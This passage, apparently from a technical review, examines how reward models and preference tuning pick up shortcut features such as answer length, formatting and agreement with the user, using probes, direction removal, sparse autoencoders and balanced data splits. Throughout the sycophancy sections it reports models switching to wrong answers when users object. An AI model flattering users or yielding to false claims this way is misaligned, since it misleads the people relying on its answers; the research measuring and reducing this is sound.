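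With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that pits correctness against style, from 69.0% to 73.1%. On the hardest pairs, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is only chance level. When the researchers instead calculated the weights once, before training, overall accuracy was 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training. They attribute this to measuring sensitivity before the reward model had formed the preferences that the weights were supposed to correct.

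## Probing a model's internal representations for the feature

Rewritten answers show how a score responds to a feature, but not what happens inside the network. An experimenter who has the model's weights can examine its activations directly. These are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that each layer produces for every token. Most reward models pass the last layer's activations for the final token, $h$, to a reward head with weights $w$, which computes the score $r = w^\top h$.

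A linear probe is another set of weights on the same activations, fitted to predict the feature instead of the verdict. To build one for length, the experimenter runs the finished reward model on a few hundred answers, records the activations, labels each answer long or short, and fits a logistic regression to predict the labels from the activations. The reward model doesn't change. If the probe classifies new answers correctly, the activations contain information about length that a weighted sum can extract, but the score may not depend on that information.

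### A feature the model encodes but doesn't use

Suppose a reward model has only two activations in its last layer, and training has produced $h_1 = q + L$ and $h_2 = q - L$, where $q$ is an answer's quality and $L$ is its length in hundreds of tokens. The reward head averages the two activations, while the probe takes half their difference.

| Answer | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
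| Good, 100 tokens | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Good, 300 tokens | 5 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weaker, 100 tokens | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weaker, 300 tokens | 4 | −2 | 1 | 3 |

The probe recovers every length exactly, and both activations change with length. But length cancels out of the score, so the model doesn't rely on it. Such information can be useful in real networks. For example, a reward model has to represent length to check whether an answer meets a requested word limit, even if it doesn't otherwise favour long answers.

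A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the activations may encode the feature in a form that no weighted sum of them can recover but that later layers can still use.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is a trained classifier, so its accuracy may partly reflect what it memorised. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They then trained the same probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a fixed, randomly chosen tag. The activations can't encode these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

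A linear probe got 97.2% right on the real task and 71.2% on the random control task. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units barely changed accuracy on the real task (97.3%) but raised it to 92.8% on the control task. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity and recommend probes with high selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units kept real accuracy at 97.2% and lowered control accuracy to 80.6%. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about where a model stores something. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4 points).

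A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a random task doesn't resemble language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model simply memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The labels take more bits to transmit if the probe has to be complicated, and this measure stayed stable across ten probe settings while accuracy did not.

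An experimenter could adapt the control task to whole answers by giving each prompt a random label and testing the probe on new answers to the same prompts.

### Properties that training made useless

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models keep information that their training task never required. They selected 69,652 pairs of past-tense sentences from MultiNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, so that tense could not help a model with the task. They trained one model on these pairs and another on equally many pairs from the full dataset, then trained probes on both models to tell past from present tense in new sentences.

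For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the model trained only on the past tense and 82.9% accurate on the model trained on a random subset of the same size. Guessing would give 50%. The same comparison gave 78.8% and 79.5% for whether the subject was singular or plural, and 75.5% and 76.1% for the object. The probe therefore detected no effect of restricting training to the past tense. In preference data, the past-tense set would correspond to a matched split and the random subset to its size-matched control.

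Here too, most of the information was present before training, in the word vectors that the models started with, which had been trained on other text. When the researchers trained a model on the full dataset but started from random vectors, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

A matched split does not train a model to discard a feature, and an artificial task in the same paper suggests that even a balanced split may not remove it. The model had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. Like length in a balanced split, the presence of the "c" varied but did not predict the correct answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with smaller representations.

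A length probe will therefore probably succeed even on a reward model trained on length-balanced pairs, so its success wouldn't mean that the balancing had failed.

### Removing a direction

To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, the experimenter can delete the information and see what changes. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. If $p$ is that direction, scaled to length one, removing it means replacing $h$ with $h - (p^\top h)\,p$. The new score is

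$$r_{\text{null}} = w^\top h - (w^\top p)(p^\top h).$$

Removing the probe's direction changes the score only if $w^\top p$ is nonzero, that is, only if the reward head puts weight on that direction. In the example, the probe's direction is proportional to (1, −1) and the reward head is (½, ½). Their dot product is zero, so removing the direction doesn't change any score.

The result depends on the answers used to build the probe. A common method subtracts the average activations of answers without the feature from the average for answers with it. Suppose the experimenter's long answers are all good and the short ones all weak. The difference is then (5, −1) − (2, 0) = (3, −1), a mixture of length and quality. Removing this direction changes the score from $q$ to $0.8q - 0.4L$, so a reward model that had no length bias now subtracts 0.4 points for every 100 tokens. A probe's training data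 therefore needs balancing for the same reason that preference data does.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied removal to the language model BERT. Because a feature often occupies many directions, they trained a probe, removed its directions, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead. Before any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time.

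| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
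| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries easily, but BERT predicted words just as well after information about those boundaries was removed. Information about parts of speech clearly mattered, since removing it did much more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical role is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest, because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations at random destroyed most of its ability to predict words. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from removal, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

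In this test, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about phrase starts and ends from BERT's representations lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. So whether a model uses a feature can depend on the task, and BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it has to work out a word from its context.

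### Easily extracted features and early training

Probes may be more useful for predicting which shortcut a learner will pick up. Suppose two features predict the verdict equally well, but one changes the activations three times as much as the other. After one training step, a reward head that starts at zero gives each feature a weight proportional to its size in the activations. The score multiplies that weight by the size again, so the larger feature has nine times as much influence, even if a probe can read both perfectly. The difference may disappear with longer training, but a single epoch may be too short.

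This may explain why the network in the MRI experiments relied heavily on scanner field strength, which probably affects the whole image, but not on type of surgery. By the same reasoning, a preference learner would rely more on length and formatting than on factual correctness, which is harder to extract. Accuracy is a poor measure of this prominence because it reaches 100% for both features in the example. The number of bits, or the number of examples a probe needs, should distinguish them better.

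### Removing length from reward models

A feature's prominence in the internal representations of two finished models doesn't show which model relies on it more. Fein and colleagues found evidence for this in a study of five reward models. They computed a length direction as the difference between the average activations for padded and concise versions of correct maths solutions. Both versions solve the same problem correctly, so this method avoids the mixture of length and quality in the example above.

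The table shows how well a linear classifier separated padded from concise solutions, before and after the researchers removed one direction. The measure is the chance that the classifier gives a random padded solution a higher reading than a random concise one, so 0.5 means no separation. The last two columns show the average correlation between length and score among 64 generated solutions to the same problem, before and after they removed a separately fitted direction.

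| Reward model | Separation before | Separation after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.297 | −0.005 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.022 | −0.007 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 1.00 | 0.66 | −0.005 | −0.008 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.024 | −0.013 |

Probes recovered length least accurately from DeBERTa, even though its scores tracked length most closely. They recovered it almost perfectly from the other four models, whose scores barely changed with length among ordinary solutions. Ranking these models by probe accuracy would therefore have misidentified which ones were biased towards long answers.

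Removal worked best on models with the most length bias. On RewardBench 2, DeBERTa's correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For the Allen Institute's model, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44, probably because that model had penalised padding and removal weakened the penalty. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose the best of the 64 maths solutions, removal raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa (32.8% to 36.4%). On general prompts, answers chosen after removal won 54.4% of length-adjusted comparisons for DeBERTa and about 51.6% for the three Skywork models, but only 46.2% for the Allen Institute's model.

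Tests on new data are essential here. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that subtracting a feature's estimated contribution brings measured reliance on the feature to zero by construction on the data used to make the estimate, regardless of the reliance on other data.

The method did not work for the bias toward agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues built a direction by contrasting answers that repeated a user's suggestion with answers that didn't. On one set of questions, removing this direction from the larger Skywork Qwen model cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. They conclude that the bias is too entangled with useful signals for a linear correction. The choice of contrast probably contributed, because the direction represents agreement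 in general rather than agreement with mistakes.

### Subtracting a probe from the reward

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) ran into this problem while building the probe for *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. When they trained it only on questions of opinion, it classified all agreement as sycophantic. They therefore added questions with a correct answer, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. The full set, which also included open-ended questions and comments on poems, had 398 examples. Applied to a middle layer of the reward model, the probe correctly classified 94% of held-out examples.

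Instead of removing a direction, they subtracted the probe's reading $S$ from the original reward $R$:

$$\hat R = R - \lambda S.$$

They set $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward among comments on the same poem. For a probe on the last layer, removing a direction is the special case $\lambda = w^\top p$, which removes only the weight the reward head gave that direction. A freely chosen $\lambda$ can go further and make a neutral reward model penalize the feature.

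To test the penalty, a language model wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the reward model selected one. The user claimed to like the poem, claimed to dislike it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged how often the stated opinion made the comment more positive. With the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter model, the gap in this rate between liked and disliked poems widened as the number of candidates grew, but with the penalty it narrowed. A smaller reward model, Starling, already narrowed the gap without a penalty, and the penalty narrowed it further. This fits the formula, which lowers the reward for sycophancy whether or not the reward model favoured it.

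However, the probe may also have detected strong opinions, because its 92 examples about poems contrasted strongly positive or negative comments with neutral ones. If so, it would steer selection towards bland comments, which would also narrow the gap. Checking whether comments became blander when the user gave no opinion would test this. Papadatos and Freedman leave any loss in overall performance to later work.

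### Probing for the feedback itself

Researchers can also probe for the preference signal instead of a named shortcut. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tuned four small language models with DPO, either to be helpful and harmless or to be toxic. They trained probes to separate texts the feedback would have rewarded from texts it would have punished. The probes were at least 99.8% accurate in every case.

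The probe result doesn't establish that tuning taught the models the distinction. The texts were rewrites that differed in toxicity, danger or bias, and a language model can probably represent those differences before any tuning. Running the same probe on the untuned models would show whether they already did, but the main results don't include that test.

A harder test used models tuned by reinforcement learning to write positive film reviews, with a reward based on sentiment ratings for individual words. The probes' estimates usually had the right sign but correlated only weakly with those ratings (rank correlations of 0.02 to 0.09). Marks and colleagues also switched off internal features that GPT-4 had described as relevant to the task. Average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and did not change in the third. These results are better evidence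 of whether the models used the features than the probe accuracies are, and they suggest that those features explained only a small part of what tuning had changed.

### Reward models built on sparse autoencoders

These internal features came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a list of activations as a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. In one common version,

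$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b,$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat h$ close to $h$. Because only a few features are active at once, each tends to correspond to something a person can name, such as computer code or flattery. A linear probe needs labels for a feature chosen in advance, while an autoencoder produces a vocabulary of candidates without labels. Researchers can apply the same tool to the preference data to search for shortcuts nobody has named.

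Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put an autoencoder inside the reward model. They trained it on the middle layer of Llama 3 models, discarded the later layers, and attached a reward head directly to the features. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this gives 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active for any answer. The score is the sum of each feature's activation times its weight:

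$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

In such a model, the weights show whether an encoded feature is used. A feature with a weight of zero can be active without affecting the score, and a developer can change one weight without changing the scores of answers in which that feature is inactive. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as covering calculations and programming. The researchers changed the weights of some safety-related features, which shifted scores on the intended data and had little effect on other data.

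The explanation depends on the features being named accurately. Preference training froze the autoencoder but kept updating the layers below it, so a feature that activates on calculations could come to activate on long answers too. A description based on a few example texts might miss this. Varying an answer's length and measuring which features respond would be a useful check.

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders to examine what preference tuning rewards. They froze two Gemma 2 language models and trained a small adapter that could only strengthen or weaken autoencoder features in one layer. They trained it on pairs from UltraFeedback, using a loss related to DPO that averages over tokens. An automatic classifier sorted features into style (formatting, lists, punctuation) and alignment (ethics, safety, honesty). They then switched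 off the adapter's changes to each group and measured the preference loss.

| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Adapter without alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Adapter without style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Adapter without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Switching off the style features undid 58% of the adapter's improvement in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one. Switching off the alignment features undid 1% and 6%, respectively. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the models learned to treat presentation as a stand-in for quality.

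The experiment shows that the adapter used style features to fit the preference data, but ordinary tuning may work differently. The adapter reduced the larger model's accuracy on school maths from 75.7% to zero, whereas a fully tuned version scored 77.8%. Correctness and relevance are classed as neither style nor alignment features, so the weak effect of alignment features doesn't mean quality had little influence. Training the same adapter on a version of UltraFeedback balanced for formatting would show how much of the emphasis on style came from the data.

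### Retraining only the reward head

Last-layer retraining is the most direct way to combine probes and splits, and it recovered much of the lost accuracy in the experiments with land and water birds. For a reward model, the experimenter freezes every layer below the reward head and fits a new head on a balanced split. If the new head does well on conflict pairs, the activations already contained the core features and the old head had put too much weight on the shortcut.

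In the earlier example, full retraining on the balanced split gave 74% accuracy on pairs where the longer answer won and 66% on conflict pairs. If training a new head alone gives 73% and 65%, the original activations already contained nearly everything that full retraining could use. If it gives only 56% and 54%, the new head no longer favours length but uses little else that predicts the preferred answer, and full retraining must have changed what the lower layers compute.

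With the lower layers frozen, the linear analysis of DPO applies almost directly to the reward head, with activations as the features, so balancing can again produce a penalty on length. The head for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 weights, so it can fit 700 pairs perfectly whatever the labels. The experimenter therefore needs to penalize large weights and train a control head on a random subset of the same size.

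The main attraction of probing is that it takes little computing. One pass through the network yields the activations for every pair, and fitting a head to them takes very little more. An experimenter could try balanced, matched and shortcut-heavy sets, each with its control and several random draws, using less computing than one full training run. Fitting heads to the untuned base model's activations as well would show what preference training had added.

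| Method | Question it answers | What it requires | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Do the activations contain the feature? | The model's weights and answers labelled for the feature | One pass over the labelled answers |
| Removing a direction | Does the score depend on that direction? | The same, plus test answers | One more pass to rescore answers |
| New reward head on a balanced split | Can the existing activations support a score without the shortcut? | The model's weights and preference pairs | One pass over the pairs |
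| Full retraining on a balanced split | What does this kind of learner absorb from this data? | A base model and preference pairs | One training run per split |

Probing requires a reward model's weights, and splitting the original pairs requires its training data, so the choice between them often depends on which of these the developer has released. Every method in the table also needs a way to measure the feature. A program can measure length by counting tokens, but for sycophancy, Papadatos and Freedman had to decide which kinds of agreement should count before they could train a probe.

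## Sycophancy, a feature that needs a judge to measure

Nobody can recognise sycophancy from the answer alone. If a user writes "Lightning never strikes the same place twice, right?", the reply "Yes, that's right" is sycophantic. The same reply to "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, right?" is correct. Agreement is the shortcut feature, correctness is the core feature, and sycophancy appears where they conflict. To balance a training set for sycophancy, an experimenter has to know what the user claimed in each pair and whether the claim was true.

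### Labelling an answer as sycophantic

The simplest measure of sycophancy is agreement with the user, regardless of whether the user's claim is true. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) defines agreement as a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly an answer endorses the position in the user's message. A language model can assign such scores, but a high score isn't a fault when the user is right.

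*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) defines sycophancy much more narrowly, as agreement with a claim that the model knows to be false. Its test pairs come only from facts that a model judges correctly, because it might otherwise agree out of ignorance. This gives clean labels, but ordinary preference data is full of opinions, plans and claims that nobody has checked.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a grader for such data. A language model lists the claims in the user's message and labels each one valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It also rates how open the user seems to correction, then places the answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). A fixed table combines these labels and flags "inappropriate agreement" when the answer fails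 to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers by hand, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 275 (92%). All 24 mistakes were false alarms, so it wrongly flagged 14% of the 168 acceptable answers. False alarms matter more when comparing two answers. If they occurred independently, the grader would flag exactly one answer in about 24% of pairs whose answers are both acceptable. In the preference data it later graded, the flags differed in only 13% to 20% of pairs, so false alarms could explain many of those differences. Mistakes about the claim itself matter less, because they tend to affect both answers alike.

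### Agreement in three sets of human verdicts

Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded about 42,000 conversations from three preference datasets. Crowdworkers labelled HH-RLHF, visitors to a public website voted in Chatbot Arena, and annotators in five countries chose among four answers for Community Alignment. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other minus how often it was less agreeable.

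| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Invalid, user open to correction | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |
| Unverifiable, user not open to correction | +5.6 | +17.2 | −1.4 |

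Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of pairs in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Longer answers had a similar advantage in the datasets of Singhal and colleagues. The gap for inappropriate agreement was much smaller, at 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

Annotators also disliked unnecessary correction. Preferred answers were less likely to challenge a claim that deserved support, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena and 2.5 in HH-RLHF. This preference is legitimate, but a learner could satisfy it by challenging users less often overall, even when they are wrong.

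Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the pressure to agree is local and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the idea that annotators generally teach models to flatter. The table supports the claim that the pressure is local, since its sign and size both vary. The claim about appropriateness fits Chatbot Arena less well, because the largest gap reported there is for invalid moral claims. Some of the small negative values may be due to chance. The researchers reported any slice with more than 100 pairs, and with 100 pairs, half of them ties, the standard error is about 7 points.

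A dataset that is nearly balanced overall can contain slices with opposite tendencies. Among American annotators in Community Alignment, the gap was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and −14.2 points for contested claims about the user's own character or abilities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing and reweighting each slice before training. They did not train a model on the reweighted data, so their results don't show what a model would learn from the verdicts, only which responses the verdicts favor.

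The researchers did change the training signal in a separate experiment, in which a small Llama model learned from a model judge's scores. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one version of the judge's instructions emphasised the value and another emphasised its opposite. Emphasising the value produced more inappropriate agreement than emphasising its opposite in all 20 cases, but the average difference was only 3 percentage points (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers had picked values likely to favour agreement, and 20 randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions.

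### Balancing with a judge that makes mistakes

An experimenter who balances a training set for sycophancy can only balance the judge's labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three language models grade which of two answers was more agreeable, or whether they tied. Any two graders gave the same verdict on only 54% to 61% of answer pairs. When two graders disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least 20% to 23%, depending on which two are compared. Many of these errors are probably mild, such as calling a small difference a tie.

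Suppose the preferred answer truly has more of the feature in 650 of 1,000 pairs, and the judge gets the comparison backwards 20% of the time, regardless of which answer was preferred.

| True comparison | Judge: preferred answer has more | Judge: preferred answer has less |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer has more | 520 | 130 |
| Preferred answer has less | 70 | 280 |
| All pairs | 590 | 410 |

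To balance the judge's labels, the experimenter keeps all 410 pairs on the right and draws 410 at random from the 590 on the left. About 361 of those drawn are correctly labelled. A check with the same judge would show exactly 50%, but the preferred answer truly has more of the feature in 361 + 130 = 491 of the 820 pairs, or 60%. The excess over one half has fallen by only a third, from 15 points to 10.

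If $s$ is the true share before balancing, $e$ the judge's error rate and $q$ the share according to the judge, the true share after balancing is

$$s' = \tfrac12 + \left(s-\tfrac12\right)\frac{e(1-e)}{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = s(1-e) + (1-s)e.$$

| Judge's error rate | Share according to the judge | True share after balancing | Imbalance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| 5% | 63.5% | 53.1% | 80% |
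| 10% | 62.0% | 55.7% | 62% |
| 20% | 59.0% | 59.9% | 34% |
| 30% | 56.0% | 62.8% | 15% |

A reward model that could detect only the true feature would learn a bonus of ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.40 from the supposedly balanced set, compared with 0.62 from the original.

An experimenter who knows the judge's error rate can correct for it by discarding more pairs. Keeping a third of the 590 pairs and all of the 410 gives a true share of 50%, although the judge's labels would show 32%. But if the judge's error rate were 10%, the same procedure would overshoot, giving a true share of 44%.

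Another option is to use two judges and keep only the pairs on which they agree. If their mistakes were independent, the error rate among the remaining pairs would be about 6%, and balancing would bring the true share to 54% with 500 pairs left. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

All these figures are based on the assumption that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the verdicts. A judge that misses sycophancy in well-written answers would violate this assumption, because those answers also win more often.

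### Sycophancy from apparently neutral pairs

Even a perfect judge might not solve the problem. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through the training of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model with published data and intermediate versions. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of its models answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected without naming another option, for instance with "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." The measure of sycophancy was how often the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 such objections. This measure needs no judge because the questions have known answers.

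The sycophancy rate was 12.5% before DPO and 31.6% after it. Roughly half of the 260,000 or so DPO pairs followed the recipe of Geng and colleagues, in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote every preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected answer. Most of the rest came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Training on the Qwen3 pairs alone gave a rate of 38.1%, and training on the GPT-judged pairs alone gave 21.1%.

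The researchers found no pairs that rewarded giving in to a mistaken user. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of those. The researchers also had a language model score agreement in every pair, and by this measure the data penalised sycophancy. When exactly one answer endorsed a false claim, that answer won only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when exactly one endorsed a true claim.

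The effect grew with the number of single-pair examples used for training:

| Randomly chosen pairs | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

It therefore took at least 75,000 pairs to reach the released DPO model's level. Blank and colleagues infer that over 70% of the full dataset could be removed without affecting sycophancy. 75,000 is 29% of the full 260,000, but these pairs all came from the half with the stronger effect. Removing 70% at random would leave only about 36,000 pairs from that half, and judging by the table, training on that many alone would give a rate of around 23%. The researchers didn't test a random cut of the full dataset.

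The growth may also come from longer training. Each model was trained on its pairs once, in batches of 128, so 10,000 pairs gave about 78 updates and 75,000 gave about 586. Repeating the smaller set until the number of updates matched would show whether the growth requires more examples or just more updates.

Filtering also had little effect on sycophancy. The researchers ranked the pairs by comparing the change DPO made in the model's activations with the difference between the two answers in each pair, then removed the 60,000 highest-ranked. In earlier work, removing the top 30,000 had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. The researchers also used another method to select the 25,000 pairs that should most encourage yielding to pressure, but training on them under OLMo's own settings produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs.

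Two selection methods failed, but a better one may exist. However, the random subsets also suggest that the signal is spread thinly over many pairs. Filtering works poorly against such a signal because the remaining pairs still push in the same direction. In the linear analysis of DPO, the final weight on a feature depends on how reliably it predicts the winner, not on how many pairs contain it. Cancelling the signal requires pairs that push the other way.

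### Whether the training method is the source

Blank and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is "a feature of the method itself". Six other methods that contrast preferred with rejected answers raised the rate to between 32% and 45%, while imitating only the preferred answers raised it to 21.3%. Contrasting the answers therefore seems to amplify the effect.

But the same method can reduce sycophancy. When the researchers swapped the labels in the single-pair data, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. In the original training of Tülu 3, another open model, DPO lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers replaced the answers in Tülu's data with answers from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%. The method passes on and magnifies a difference between the two groups of answers, and the data determines whether this raises or lowers sycophancy.

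Their explanation is that the student inherits the difference between its teachers' sycophancy. Across 15 student models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Individual results are less tidy. Each teacher's own rate is in brackets:

| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
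| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |

The OLMo 2 results support the explanation, because the student became more sycophantic when the preferred answers came from the more sycophantic teacher, even though that teacher was smaller. The middle two rows contradict it. Qwen3 14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, yet preferring its answers doubled the student's rate of sycophancy. Some other difference between larger and smaller Qwen models must contribute. It might be that the larger ones follow instructions more readily, since six of the 11 objections told the model to do something, such as correct itself or try again.

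Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion after testing some of the same models. They ran OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised tuning. On a test in which the user argues for a wrong answer, DPO raised OLMo 3's sycophancy rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

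The two studies are compatible if the kind of objection matters. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that named a specific wrong option, and OLMo 3 gave in to those 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it. DPO therefore had almost no room to increase this form of sycophancy, but it had plenty of room to increase how often the model gave in to a bare "you are wrong". The results of Yang and colleagues don't fully rule out preference training as a cause, because much of the supervised tuning data came from models that had been through it.

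The studies also differ on whether preferred or rejected answers in OLMo 3's preference data are more sycophantic. Yang and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and preferred answers scored higher along it than rejected ones. Blank and colleagues used a language-model judge, which gave slightly higher agreement scores to the rejected answers. The direction may partly measure a cheerful or personal tone, since some of the highest-scoring examples were maths problems about named people, and strengthening it barely changed how sycophantic OLMo 3's answers were. But the judge could have missed subtle differences. A training set balanced by one measure would still be unbalanced by the other.

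### When balancing changes nothing

Balancing OLMo 3's data for agreement as a whole would probably backfire. In the 9,895 pairs where the judge found that exactly one answer agreed with the user, the agreeing answer won 34% of the time. An experimenter who discarded pairs the agreeing answer lost until it won half would mostly remove pairs in which the preferred answer corrected a false claim. Among false claims, the agreeing answer would then win about 18% of the time, up from 10.6%.

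A better split would include equal numbers of true and false user claims. The data has 1,481 such pairs about true claims and 3,761 about false ones, so the split would keep all the true-claim pairs and 1,481 of the false-claim pairs. In that set, agreement wins 49% of the time and the correct response wins 88%. Agreement and correctness are then almost uncorrelated, so the linear analysis predicts neither a bonus nor a penalty for agreement. The experimenter would still have to check whether the selection changed other features, such as length.

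This split can be informative even if the judge's errors leave much of the imbalance in place. If visible agreement caused the whole rise from 12% to 32% in how often the learner switches to wrong answers, removing even a third of the imbalance should lower the rate to roughly 25%, a drop that should be detectable over several training runs. If the learner instead consistently switches as often as one trained on a random subset of the same size, that would be evidence against visible agreement as the main cause, though it couldn't exclude a contribution of a few points.

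As with length, training on a shortcut-heavy set, here one where the answer endorsing a false claim always wins, would check the measurement. A test that used only objections the starting model already gives in to 97% of the time would fail this check, because the rate could rise by at most three percentage points.

A null result wouldn't show that the preference data is harmless. The 2,962 pairs in the proposed split are about 1% of OLMo 3's data. Also, reversing labels in the single-pair half changed the student's rate from 38.1% to 0.6%, although the judge found little agreement in either set of answers. Balancing the pairs by which model wrote the preferred answer would test for that kind of influence. This test doesn't need a sycophancy judge, because OLMo 3's developers recorded which model wrote each answer.

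## Features found by machine instead of named in advance

Researchers tested length, bold text and agreement because they suspected that preference learners relied on them. Nobody builds a balanced split for a feature that nobody suspects, however much a learner relies on it. Several recent methods therefore search the data for candidate features first, but the resulting lists don't show whether a learner relies on any of those features.

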